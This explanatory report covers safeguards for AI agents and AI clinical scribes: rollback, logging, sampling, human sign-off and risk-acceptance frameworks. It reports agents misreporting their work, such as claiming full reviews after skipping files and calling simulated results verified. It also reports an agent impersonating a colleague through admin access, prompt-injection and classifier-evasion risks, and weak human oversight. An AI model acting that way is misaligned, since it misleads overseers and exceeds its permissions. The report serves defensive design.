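A compensating action is a new write, often to a system that somebody else controls, so it can fail. A bank trying to recover a stolen payment may find that the thief has emptied the account. A supplier may already have shipped the order, or someone may have acted on a mistaken email before the correction arrives. If a model composes the compensating action, it can also cancel the wrong order.

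Lost replies cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the assistant asks a payment service for a refund and the connection drops. The assistant can't tell whether the service issued the refund or never received the request. If it tries again, the company may receive two refunds and have to return one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

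The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique label sent with each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, putting a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. A language model writes each request afresh, so a retry may be worded differently, and a key calculated from the wording won't match. Ordinary code should therefore create the key once, store it and reuse it for retries. If the service doesn't support such keys, the company has to find out what happened to the first request before it sends another.

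### AgentRewind: going back to an earlier checkpoint

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, published in August, built a system that lets an agent undo its own recent work. It restores the agent's files together with its context, the text that the model sees before each step. It works like this:

1. At each model call, software records the context and saves the state of the workspace, the folder that holds the agent's files. It keeps these copies outside the workspace.
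2. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints.
3. It chooses one and writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The software restores the files and the context to that point, adds the note and restarts the agent.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. After each submission, a checking program told the agent the first requirement it had failed. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

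| What happens after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on from its current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| The agent carries on, and another model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent can use AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task that shows where the gain comes from, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and then list a set of images, including six deliberately damaged test files that had to stay unchanged. The agent, using GPT-5.4 mini, ran the listing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without rewind later made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the listing, kept its repairs to the library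 and ran the program again with the right setting.

Restoring the files mattered most. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it carried on with neither the files nor the context restored. It completed 65.9% when Zhuang and colleagues restored only the files, and 43.9% when they restored only the context. Without the notes from abandoned attempts, it completed 51.2%.

The size of the gain probably depends on the tasks. On the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues' own tasks include many ordinary operations that the usual tools can't undo, so they suit a rewind system well.

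Like discarding a Bauplan branch, a rewind does not undo payments or other outside effects. The restored context no longer contains the payment, so the agent may pay again unless it mentioned the payment in its note. Wang and colleagues describe a security study that demonstrated this kind of double payment in other checkpoint systems. A record of payments that survives the rewind, and code that checks this record before each new payment, would prevent the repeat.

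The system also depends on an outside check to reveal errors. A well-formed but false account number passes every check, so the supplier assistant would have no reason to rewind. A manipulated agent would also have no reason to undo what an attacker wanted. A company that wants rollback as a safeguard against attacks has to be able to start it without the agent's cooperation.

### Where errors enter long tasks

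Wang and colleagues' study from November 2026 helps explain why detection is hard. They looked for the earliest error that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In the larger of their two collections, this error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible about two thirds of the run's length later. Of these first errors, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were invented facts or results.

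In 68 of the runs (72%), the agents had evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but they acted on it in only 7. In one case, an agent that was checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported them as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next step but kept the underlying false belief.

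Wang and colleagues then judged which safeguards could have caught each error. A separate model that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of them, a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67%, and checking beliefs against the actual files or databases 43%. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

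This result looks less favourable to rollback than the AgentRewind results, but the two are consistent. AgentRewind adds a note about what went wrong, and its success rate fell sharply without that note. The note gives the agent a reason to do something different after the rollback has removed the damage.

The percentages for safeguards are rough because Claude annotated the runs, no human checked a sample of its annotations, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. Almost none of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study gives little evidence about recovering live business data.

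Wang and colleagues describe one such write from a different experiment. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited for 81 turns. Nobody restored the account's name, and rewinding the agent's context wouldn't have restored it either. An alert on changes to user accounts would have caught the write at once, long before the task visibly failed.

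### What to record

David C advises designers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes, its tool use and its API calls. OWASP likewise recommends logging as a way to limit damage. For the supplier assistant, a useful log would contain the following:

| Record | Contents | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email, the rest of the prompt and the model version | Finding every write that drew on a forged email |
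| Proposed change | The supplier, field and value that the model returned | Separating the model's errors from errors in other software |
| Policy decision | The rule that allowed or refused the change, and who approved it | Finding rules that are too loose |
| Actual change | The old and new values, the time and the number of rows changed | Undoing the write |
| Failed calls | Every refused or broken request | Noticing an attack before it succeeds |

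The proposed and actual changes need separate log entries because they can differ. A proposed correction may change no rows, or a database trigger may change a second table that was not in the proposal. For each tool call, AgentRewind, for example, logs the name, arguments, result and any error, along with the state of the files before and after.

Failed calls should trigger their own alert. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attack, so failures may reveal its early stages. If one sender's emails lead to five refused attempts to change a bank account in an afternoon, someone should look at them before a sixth attempt. Such alerts work less well against a thief who sends one email to each of a thousand companies, because each company sees only one failure.

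The agent must not be able to alter the log. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files. So an agent's own report of its work is a poor record even when nobody is attacking. The software around the model should write the log entries, using an account that can add them but not edit or delete them. The log should also be kept on a separate system with separate credentials, because a copy stored with the live data can be lost with it, as PocketOS's backups were.

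A complete log also creates risks. It collects bank details and personal emails in one place, so few people should have access to it. It also preserves any instructions an attacker has planted. If a company asks a language model to search the log for suspicious activity, the model may read those instructions, so it should have no tools that change data.

### How many clean samples are enough

Alerts catch only the patterns that somebody thought of. To estimate how often the assistant makes other mistakes, the company can have a person compare a random sample of writes with their sources. Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, because a reviewer who checks 5% of writes will miss most of them.

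Suppose the true error rate is *p*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen writes are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A clean sample of 300 writes supports an error rate below about 1 in 100, and a clean sample of 3,000 supports one below 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower. If the reviewer finds a single error among the 3,000, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 630.

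Checking 3,000 writes at two minutes each takes 100 hours. An assistant that makes 200 writes a day with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still make one bad write every five days on average. The calculation depends on three assumptions.

The bound assumes that the samples are independent, but errors often come in groups, for example when the assistant misreads one supplier's price list and gets all 100 rows wrong. If the reviewer takes 3,000 writes from 30 such lists, and each list is either all right or all wrong, the sample contains only 30 independent cases and the bound is about 1 in 10. Wang and colleagues recommend treating whole tasks as the unit for this reason. Drawing single writes at random from a long period also reduces the problem.

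**The reviewer misses nothing.** If the reviewer notices only 70% of errors, the bound for 3,000 clean samples becomes 3/(0.7 × 3,000), or about 1 in 700. Errors that the source also contains are worse, because comparing the write with a forged email will never reveal them. (The next section looks at how well people check a model's work.)

The bound assumes that conditions stay the same. A new model version, a changed prompt or a new group of suppliers can change the error rate, so the count should then restart. At 50 samples a day, reaching 3,000 takes 60 working days, and the model provider may well release an update in that time. The bound doesn't cover attacks, because attackers can change conditions at any time, as a later section explains.

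An overall error rate can also hide errors in the writes that matter most. If one write in 100 changes a bank account, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are correct, the error rate for bank changes could still be as high as about 1 in 10. The company should therefore sample each kind of write separately. At 200 writes a day, only about two would change a bank account, so the company could confirm every one by phone.

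## Human sign-off as the check: AI-drafted clinical notes

An employee can carefully make two phone calls a day about changed bank accounts, but many doctors now have much more to check. An *ambient scribe*, a program that listens to consultations, drafts their clinical notes, and the doctors have to approve each draft before it enters the patient's record. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how good the drafts are, but much less is known about how well people check them.

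### From conversation to record

A note usually takes this route:

1. A phone or computer records the consultation.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, covering the patient's history, any examination, the doctor's assessment and the plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.
5. The signed note becomes part of the patient's record.

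Once the clinician signs the note, other staff rely on it, so the signature works like a commit. Before then, ordinary code can verify a few things, such as whether the note has the required headings and whether a named drug exists. Validation is almost entirely up to the clinician, who is often the only member of staff who heard the conversation and knows the intended dose. If the clinician misses a wrong dose, the next doctor will probably treat it as fact, and the next model that summarises the record may repeat it as fact.

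### Errors in the drafts

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes using scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a trainee doctor read the physician's, while one of the scribes drafted a note from the conversation. The trainees then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors, spread over 31 of the drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

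Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated visits to five scribes and compared each note with a list of the key facts it should contain. On average, 26.3% of these facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up about three quarters of the errors. The average note had three errors that could have caused moderate to severe harm. For the free product, 46.1% of the facts were missing or wrong, compared with 16.7–23.3% for the four commercial ones. The free product also made the most dangerous error. The doctor had ordered immediate admission for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, and had named an antibiotic and its dose. The draft listed admission only as a possibility and made antibiotics depend on confirming an infection.

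The best figures for real visits come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, inventions in 11.5%, and real information that was misattributed or didn't belong in 9.3%. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. They reported no faults in about two thirds of the drafts.

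The lower numbers at UC Davis may reflect how errors were counted rather than a better scribe. Anderson's graders checked notes against a list of facts, whereas the UC Davis physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and spent 38 seconds on the questionnaire. If the draft left out something the patient said and the physician had forgotten it too, it wasn't counted as an omission.

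A scribe's measured error rate can depend more on what counts as an error than on the product. In the preprint *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One AI model listed possible errors in the 565 notes, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they were shown. But when the researchers gave the refuting models a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of possible errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. If a hospital compares two scribes by their published error rates, the difference may therefore come from how the errors were counted.

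Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by an AI scribe vendor that found invented content in 31% of AI-drafted notes and in 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. In a Veterans Health Administration comparison that UW Medicine summarises, blinded raters scored notes by human clinicians above those from 11 AI scribes in all five test visits.

### Errors left after signing

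All the scribe error rates so far describe drafts. A patient's later care depends on the signed note. If a share *d* of drafts contains a serious error and clinicians correct a share *c* of those drafts, the share of signed notes with a serious error is

*s* = *d* × (1 − *c*)

At UC Davis, *d* was 5.3%. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had a serious error. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure *c*, but if the physicians corrected 90% of these drafts, about 40 signed notes still had a serious error. If they corrected half, about 200 did.

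The scribe's vendor did provide editing figures. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unedited, but they may still have read them. About two thirds of the rated drafts had no reported fault, so careful readers could have left even more notes unedited. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a physician caught a dangerous error, either.

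Clinicians correct more than the style of AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed 200 encounters and found that the most common edits concerned orders such as lab tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Edits to language style were much less common (7.2%). These results show that clinicians find factual errors, but not how many they miss.

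Anderson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet systematically evaluated clinicians' proofreading in real practice, so they had to cite research on other kinds of documents for the errors that remain after signing. Studies of dictated notes found errors in 4.8% to 71% of the notes that doctors had signed. In a simulation, participants who edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages frequently missed clinically relevant errors. There is still no good value for *c* for ambient scribes.

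### Why checking gets harder

Most drafts contain no serious error, which makes it harder to keep reading them closely. At the UC Davis rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft a day with a serious error. People who use a system that is usually right tend to rely on it too much, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*.

Careful reading also uses up the time that the scribe was meant to save. At two minutes a note, those 20 drafts take 40 minutes a day. Some clinicians surveyed in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* reported that editing and proofreading offset the time saved. Anderson and colleagues add that employers who pay for licences may press clinicians to see more patients in return.

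Omissions are the most common error in the three peer-reviewed studies, and probably the hardest to notice. Biro and colleagues explain that a clinician can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to recall a missing one from the visit. Recall gets harder if the clinician sees several more patients before reviewing the note. A reviewer can find a payment missing from a ledger by comparing it with the previous version, but a new clinical note has no previous version.

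A reader who wasn't at the visit can't fill gaps in the note from memory. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a clinician who received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the patient's new medicines, but it didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, so the clinician couldn't tell whether the patient had had a seizure.

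Inventions should be easier to spot, though some look like a normal part of a note. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the draft described the patient's rash under the physical examination heading. The doctor on the call is well placed to notice this, but might skim a section that most notes contain. A colleague who reads the signed note later may have no reason to doubt it.

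### Approval rates for coding agents

Coding agents also ask people for approval, and the results are easier to count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take another action. They reject 39% of the whole plans it presents.

Most requests are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the software replaced an approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

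The same commands went to "auto mode", in which a model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. People may do better if the software passes them only a few doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A doctor was present at the consultation and is professionally responsible for the note, so 13.6% would be a poor guess for *c*. The decline during a session is more relevant to clinics, because doctors also approve one draft after another.

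In a separate test, the automatic classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

For the supplier assistant, this is a reason to keep routine changes out of the approval queue, so that the employee still pays attention when a change to a bank account needs approval. The text-message confirmation that Crane proposed after the PocketOS deletion would also work better if people received these messages only for deletions of live data.

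### Who has to check under NHS England's guidance

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, makes the clinician's review a condition of using a scribe. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve any output before further action. It also relies on two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to the supplier of a digital health product and DCB0160 to the organisation that adopts it. (Both also deal with which risks are acceptable, a subject for the next section.)

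| Who | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Complete the DCB0129 safety case and register the product as a medical device where required | Monitor the product's performance and safety |
| Adopting organisation | Appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, complete the DCB0160 safety case, list of hazards and monitoring framework, and train staff | Audit notes, review incident reports and collect its own monitoring data |
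| Clinician | Check that the organisation has approved the product | Review, correct and approve each output |

The clinician's first duty in the table comes from separate NHS England advice, *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that NHS England issued new guidance on data protection and patients' rights in April 2026. Under that guidance, clinicians don't need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe in their care, but transparency is essential.

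Under the adoption guidance, organisations should analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. This is sensible because a supplier can report how many words doctors changed without knowing whether the final note was right. A hospital could estimate *s* directly by auditing a sample of signed notes against their recordings, if it keeps the recordings long enough.

NHS England also runs a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete, and it doesn't endorse any of them. If a patient is harmed, the clinician who signed the note isn't necessarily solely liable. The organisation may be liable too, although the guidance describes the law here as largely uncharted.

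The guidance names over-reliance and automation bias as risks that organisations must reduce. Its training advice includes reminding practitioners that they are still responsible for reviewing outputs. A reminder may help, but it gives a doctor no extra time and no list of what the draft left out. Official advice elsewhere has the same weakness. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that documents on AI scribes agree most clearly on verification by the clinician, but that automation bias makes this safeguard unstable. One document requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", although completeness is the hardest of the three to confirm by reading the draft.

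### Making errors easier to see

Linking each statement to its source can speed up checking. The interface in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* lets a clinician click on any sentence of a summary to see the part of the medical record it is based on. Clinicians found the interface intuitive and compatible with their limited time. This suggests that they would use it, but doesn't show that they would catch more errors.

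*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a small pilot in which physicians reviewed the records of heart failure patients using summaries that linked key details to the original documents. They often finished faster and were no less accurate. Both systems summarise existing records, but a scribe could link sentences to its transcript in the same way. Physicians could then quickly spot an invented examination, because the transcript would have no matching passage. Links wouldn't help them find an omission, because the note would have no sentence to link from.

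A second model is poor at finding omissions if it only reads the transcript and the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of this check on pairs of notes, one flawed and one clean. It measured how reliably the flawed note got the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The checks scored 0.79–0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission.

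Detection improved when the researchers split the task into two steps. A model first lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether each one appears in the note. In Anderson's test, a pregnant patient reported an aspirin allergy that two of the scribes left out. With the two-step method, the model would list "allergic to aspirin" and find it missing from the note, and the software could show that line to the doctor. The doctor would then only have to recognise the missing fact instead of recalling it.

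On real scribe notes, the settings from the benchmark no longer worked. After recalibration, one version of the method still detected more than the best of the eight ordinary checks, with half as many false alarms. A hospital would have to repeat the calibration on its own notes. The study did not measure whether busy doctors act on the software's warnings.

Software could also direct the doctor's attention to the riskiest parts of a note. In *One note in three*, errors were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented patient identities and the imaginary examinations. Of the 13 most severe errors that Anderson and colleagues found, five involved medication. A scribe could therefore list medicines, doses and allergies separately for the doctor to confirm, though these studies didn't test whether such a list helps doctors find errors. Ordinary code can flag some faults before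 the doctor reads the draft, such as a physical examination in a visit that the appointment system recorded as a telephone call.

Clinicians can help by deciding when to use a scribe and by speaking clearly. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* recommends stating important findings aloud, then checking the draft for predictable faults, such as a statement that remains in the draft after someone corrects it. Fox and colleagues found an example in which two products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly taken it back. Some clinicians already limit scribes to the sections of a note they consider reliable, according to the interviews in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

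A hospital can also watch for signs that physicians have stopped reading the drafts. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited. A rise could mean less careful reading or a better scribe, so the hospital would have to audit some of those notes to find out which. To measure *c*, it could plant known errors in drafts of simulated consultations, as in the coding experiment. If doctors correct 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, though they may read more carefully in a simulation than at the end of a full clinic. The planted errors should include omissions, since a test with only wrong doses and invented findings would probably make the review look better than it is.

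## How organisations set the residual risk they accept

A hospital that measured how many serious errors its doctors correct would still have to decide how many uncorrected errors it can accept. If nobody decides, the organisation in effect accepts whatever risk the system has. At PocketOS, nobody seems to have weighed the risk of leaving a token that could delete production data where a coding agent could read it.

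### Who decides, and what they compare

NIST publishes a voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. One chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), doesn't set how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on the use, the law and the norms of the industry. Another chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk.

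For the supplier assistant, the risk owner might be the finance director, who can switch the assistant off and whose budget covers the loss if a payment goes to the wrong place. The developer would be less suitable because they would be judging their own work. The employee who approves changes would also be less suitable because they can't control how many changes arrive or what the assistant has permission to do.

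A model's provider can't decide for an organisation how much residual risk to accept. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of a free guide that security specialists maintain, makes the organisation that builds and deploys a system responsible by default, though the organisation may share some duties with a hosting company. If a provider won't explain how it handles a risk, the organisation can accept the risk, add its own protection or go without the product.

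Risk owners also need to understand the risk they are accepting. A finance director who thinks a filter has solved prompt injection, for example, has not really accepted the risk. David C wants risk owners to know that prompt injection will remain a risk whatever product the company buys.

The person who accepts a risk often isn't the one it harms. A supplier may wait weeks for its money if a thief receives the payment, and a patient has no say in how carefully a doctor reads a draft. NIST therefore asks organisations to document the remaining risks to end users and customers who acquire the system.

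The owner should compare the remaining risk with the organisation's tolerance. The owner should also compare the assistant with the clerks who do the job now, though NIST warns that this is difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For example, a clerk may mistype more often than the assistant but is less likely to misread 100 rows of a price list in the same way.

Organisations can also compare the system with one that uses no AI. For example, a supplier could log in to a portal and type its new bank account into a form. NIST wants organisations to take such alternatives into account, and OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* asks whether the problem needs AI.

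Organisations should record their decision about how much risk to accept. NIST asks them to document their tolerances, the remaining risks and any risks they can't or won't measure. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the US privacy group EPIC, says they should also document how they arrived at the tolerance. OWASP AI Exchange recommends a *risk register*, a list of each risk's severity, owner, status and planned treatment.

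### How four frameworks treat acceptance

| Framework | Force | Who judges the risk | When the remaining risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Voluntary | The organisation's leadership | It doesn't exceed the organisation's own tolerance |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Voluntary | The organisation responsible for the system | Treating it further would cost more than the potential impact |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | The system's provider | The provider has reduced it as far as technically feasible and judges the rest acceptable |
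| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory for health IT in the NHS in England | The supplier, then the organisation that adopts the product | It meets criteria set in advance, or the clinical benefits outweigh it |

None of the four sources gives a number for acceptable residual risk. OWASP AI Exchange lists four ways to treat a risk: reduce it, transfer it (for example to an insurer), avoid it by not using AI for the job, or accept it. The work is done when the company has transferred, avoided or accepted every risk it identified, after adding safeguards if necessary. This stopping point is clear, but a careless company can reach it by accepting every risk.

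The same guide helps companies avoid spending money on threats that can't hurt them. Suppose a company worries only that an agent might leak confidential data, and the agent can't send data out. Planted text may still manipulate the agent, but it can't cause the leak, so the company doesn't have to treat that risk.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires more effort from providers than OWASP's rule does. The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and training they need. It might therefore have to add a safeguard that costs more than the likely damage, which might be optional under OWASP's rule. The remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Tests must use metrics and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand.

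Article 9 would probably not apply to the supplier assistant, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not maintaining supplier records. David C's example of a system that scores CVs would probably be covered.

The duties for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028. In March 2026 EU governments were still negotiating the amendments (Council of the EU, *Third Presidency compromise text*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the final version took effect. Guides written before the change may still give August 2026 for the listed uses.

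Under the NHS standards, the supplier and the adopting organisation each rate hazards by severity and likelihood, and compare the ratings with criteria they set earlier. If a risk remains too high and nobody can practicably reduce it, they have to consider whether the clinical benefits outweigh it. The adopting organisation's assessment is valuable because a hospital knows how little time its doctors have for checking drafts, and the supplier may not.

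### A proposed ban in medicines manufacturing

European regulators have proposed a firmer rule for factories that make medicines. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from an international scheme for medicines inspectors, would extend the rules of good manufacturing practice (GMP) to cover AI. It says large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A use is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Using an assistant to edit a factory's production records would therefore probably count as critical, even if the assistant never controls a machine. For non-critical uses, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

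The draft excludes these models because they may give different outputs for the same input. The NCSC's concern is that planted instructions can manipulate them. Making the models repeatable would meet the draft's stated objection without making them any harder to manipulate, because a model that always gave the same output could still follow a planted instruction, and would then follow it every time.

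The ban is not final. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. ISPE, a pharmaceutical industry body, argued that manufacturers should be able to use language models in critical work if they rigorously evaluate the models and keep them under control. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on safeguards that might make this possible. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions for the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

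EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text of Annex 22 to the European Commission. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft. Manufacturers can't yet assume that the final text will keep or drop the ban.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows AI as an aid but requires human review. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and production records. The letter says that an authorised person in the firm's quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that this does not specify how much review is enough. The approach also depends on reviewers catching errors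 reliably, and the evidence from clinical notes and coding agents gives little reason to assume they do.

Annex 22 also requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. This rule would be useful in any industry, but a company can't apply it without first measuring how well its staff do the job now.

Under David C's test, a language model may be the wrong choice if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk. The test doesn't ban a whole technology from a class of uses. For the supplier assistant, the finance director would ask whether the company could bear the worst that a stranger with the assistant's tools could do. If it couldn't, the company should remove or restrict the tool responsible. If the job can't be done without that tool, a person or ordinary software should do it.

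### Ordinary error in the supplier table

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 writes a month and one in 500 is wrong. Checks before the commit catch 80% of the errors, and employees correct three quarters of the rest before they do any harm. The number of lasting errors a month is

10,000 × 1/500 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1

The checks reduce 20 errors to four, and the later corrections reduce those to one. If the clerks who used to do this work left two lasting errors a month, the assistant is an improvement, and the finance director could reasonably accept the risk.

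If errors average one a month and happen independently, about 37% of months will have none and about 2% will have four or more. The director could therefore investigate any month with four or more, which would cause a false alarm about once in four years. Some lasting errors may still never come to light.

Bank account details need their own tolerance and their own sample, because a payment to the wrong account might cost £20,000, while an error that stays in the data might usually cost £50.

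### Manipulation in the supplier table

For manipulation, the director should start from what the system would let an attacker do. Suppose the assistant can change five bank accounts a day, the company notices false changes after two days, and each changed account leads to a stolen payment of £20,000. The loss is

5 accounts × 2 days × £20,000 = £200,000

This is a worst case only if all three numbers are enforced limits. If five is just the usual number of changes in a day, an attacker could change 300 in an hour. If £20,000 is the average payment, the attacker can choose the suppliers with the largest invoices. Ordinary code would have to reject the sixth change of the day and stop any first payment above £20,000 to a new account. The two-day limit depends on somebody reviewing the changes, so the company needs cover for weekends and holidays.

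Suppose the company now requires a phone call to the supplier before any account change takes effect. The database enforces this rule with the table of confirmed accounts described earlier. The table below shows how the loss changes, again using invented figures.

| Situation | False accounts in use before detection | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No call-back, limit of five changes a day | 10 | £200,000 |
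| No call-back, and the reviewer is away for two extra days | 20 | £400,000 |
| No call-back and no daily limit, with 300 suppliers | 300 | £6,000,000 |
| Call-back, and employees make every call correctly | 0 | £0 |
| Call-back, and one call in ten goes wrong | 1 on average | £20,000 on average |
| Call-back, but the employee always uses the phone number in the email | 10 | £200,000 |

After the change, a manipulated assistant can't redirect a payment by itself. The remaining risk is that the employee makes mistakes on the call-backs. If the mistakes are occasional, the call-back cuts the expected loss from a determined attack by 90%. If the employee habitually makes them, the call-back achieves nothing, and only the daily limit holds the loss to £200,000. The director could lower the limit to one account a day, which would hold the loss to £40,000 even if the calls failed completely.

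An attacker can defeat the call-back if the assistant can edit suppliers' phone numbers. The attacker first has the assistant replace Nordvik's number, then requests a change to its bank account. The employee calls the number in the supplier table and reaches the attacker. The assistant must therefore have no permission to change the number used for call-backs. A separate risk assessment for each field would probably rate a phone number as harmless, so the director has to consider everything an attacker could do with all the tools together.

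### Why the two calculations differ

The company can check its estimated rate of ordinary error by sampling. Finding no errors in a random sample of about 1,500 writes would support a rate below 1 in 500, under the 3/*n* rule from the section on monitoring. Next month's emails will probably resemble this month's, so the rate should roughly hold until something changes.

The calculation for manipulation leaves out the probability of an attack, because the attacker chooses the wording, the supplier and the timing, and the company can't estimate those choices from its own past writes. The company does control the number of accounts, the size of payments and whether a call is required.

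The decision to accept a risk should depend mainly on whether the company can survive the maximum loss. If a successful attack would cause a £200,000 loss, and a director guesses that one will happen every ten years, the average loss is £20,000 a year. That average may help when comparing the price of insurance, but the company would lose nothing in most years and £200,000 in the year of an attack, which could bankrupt a small firm.

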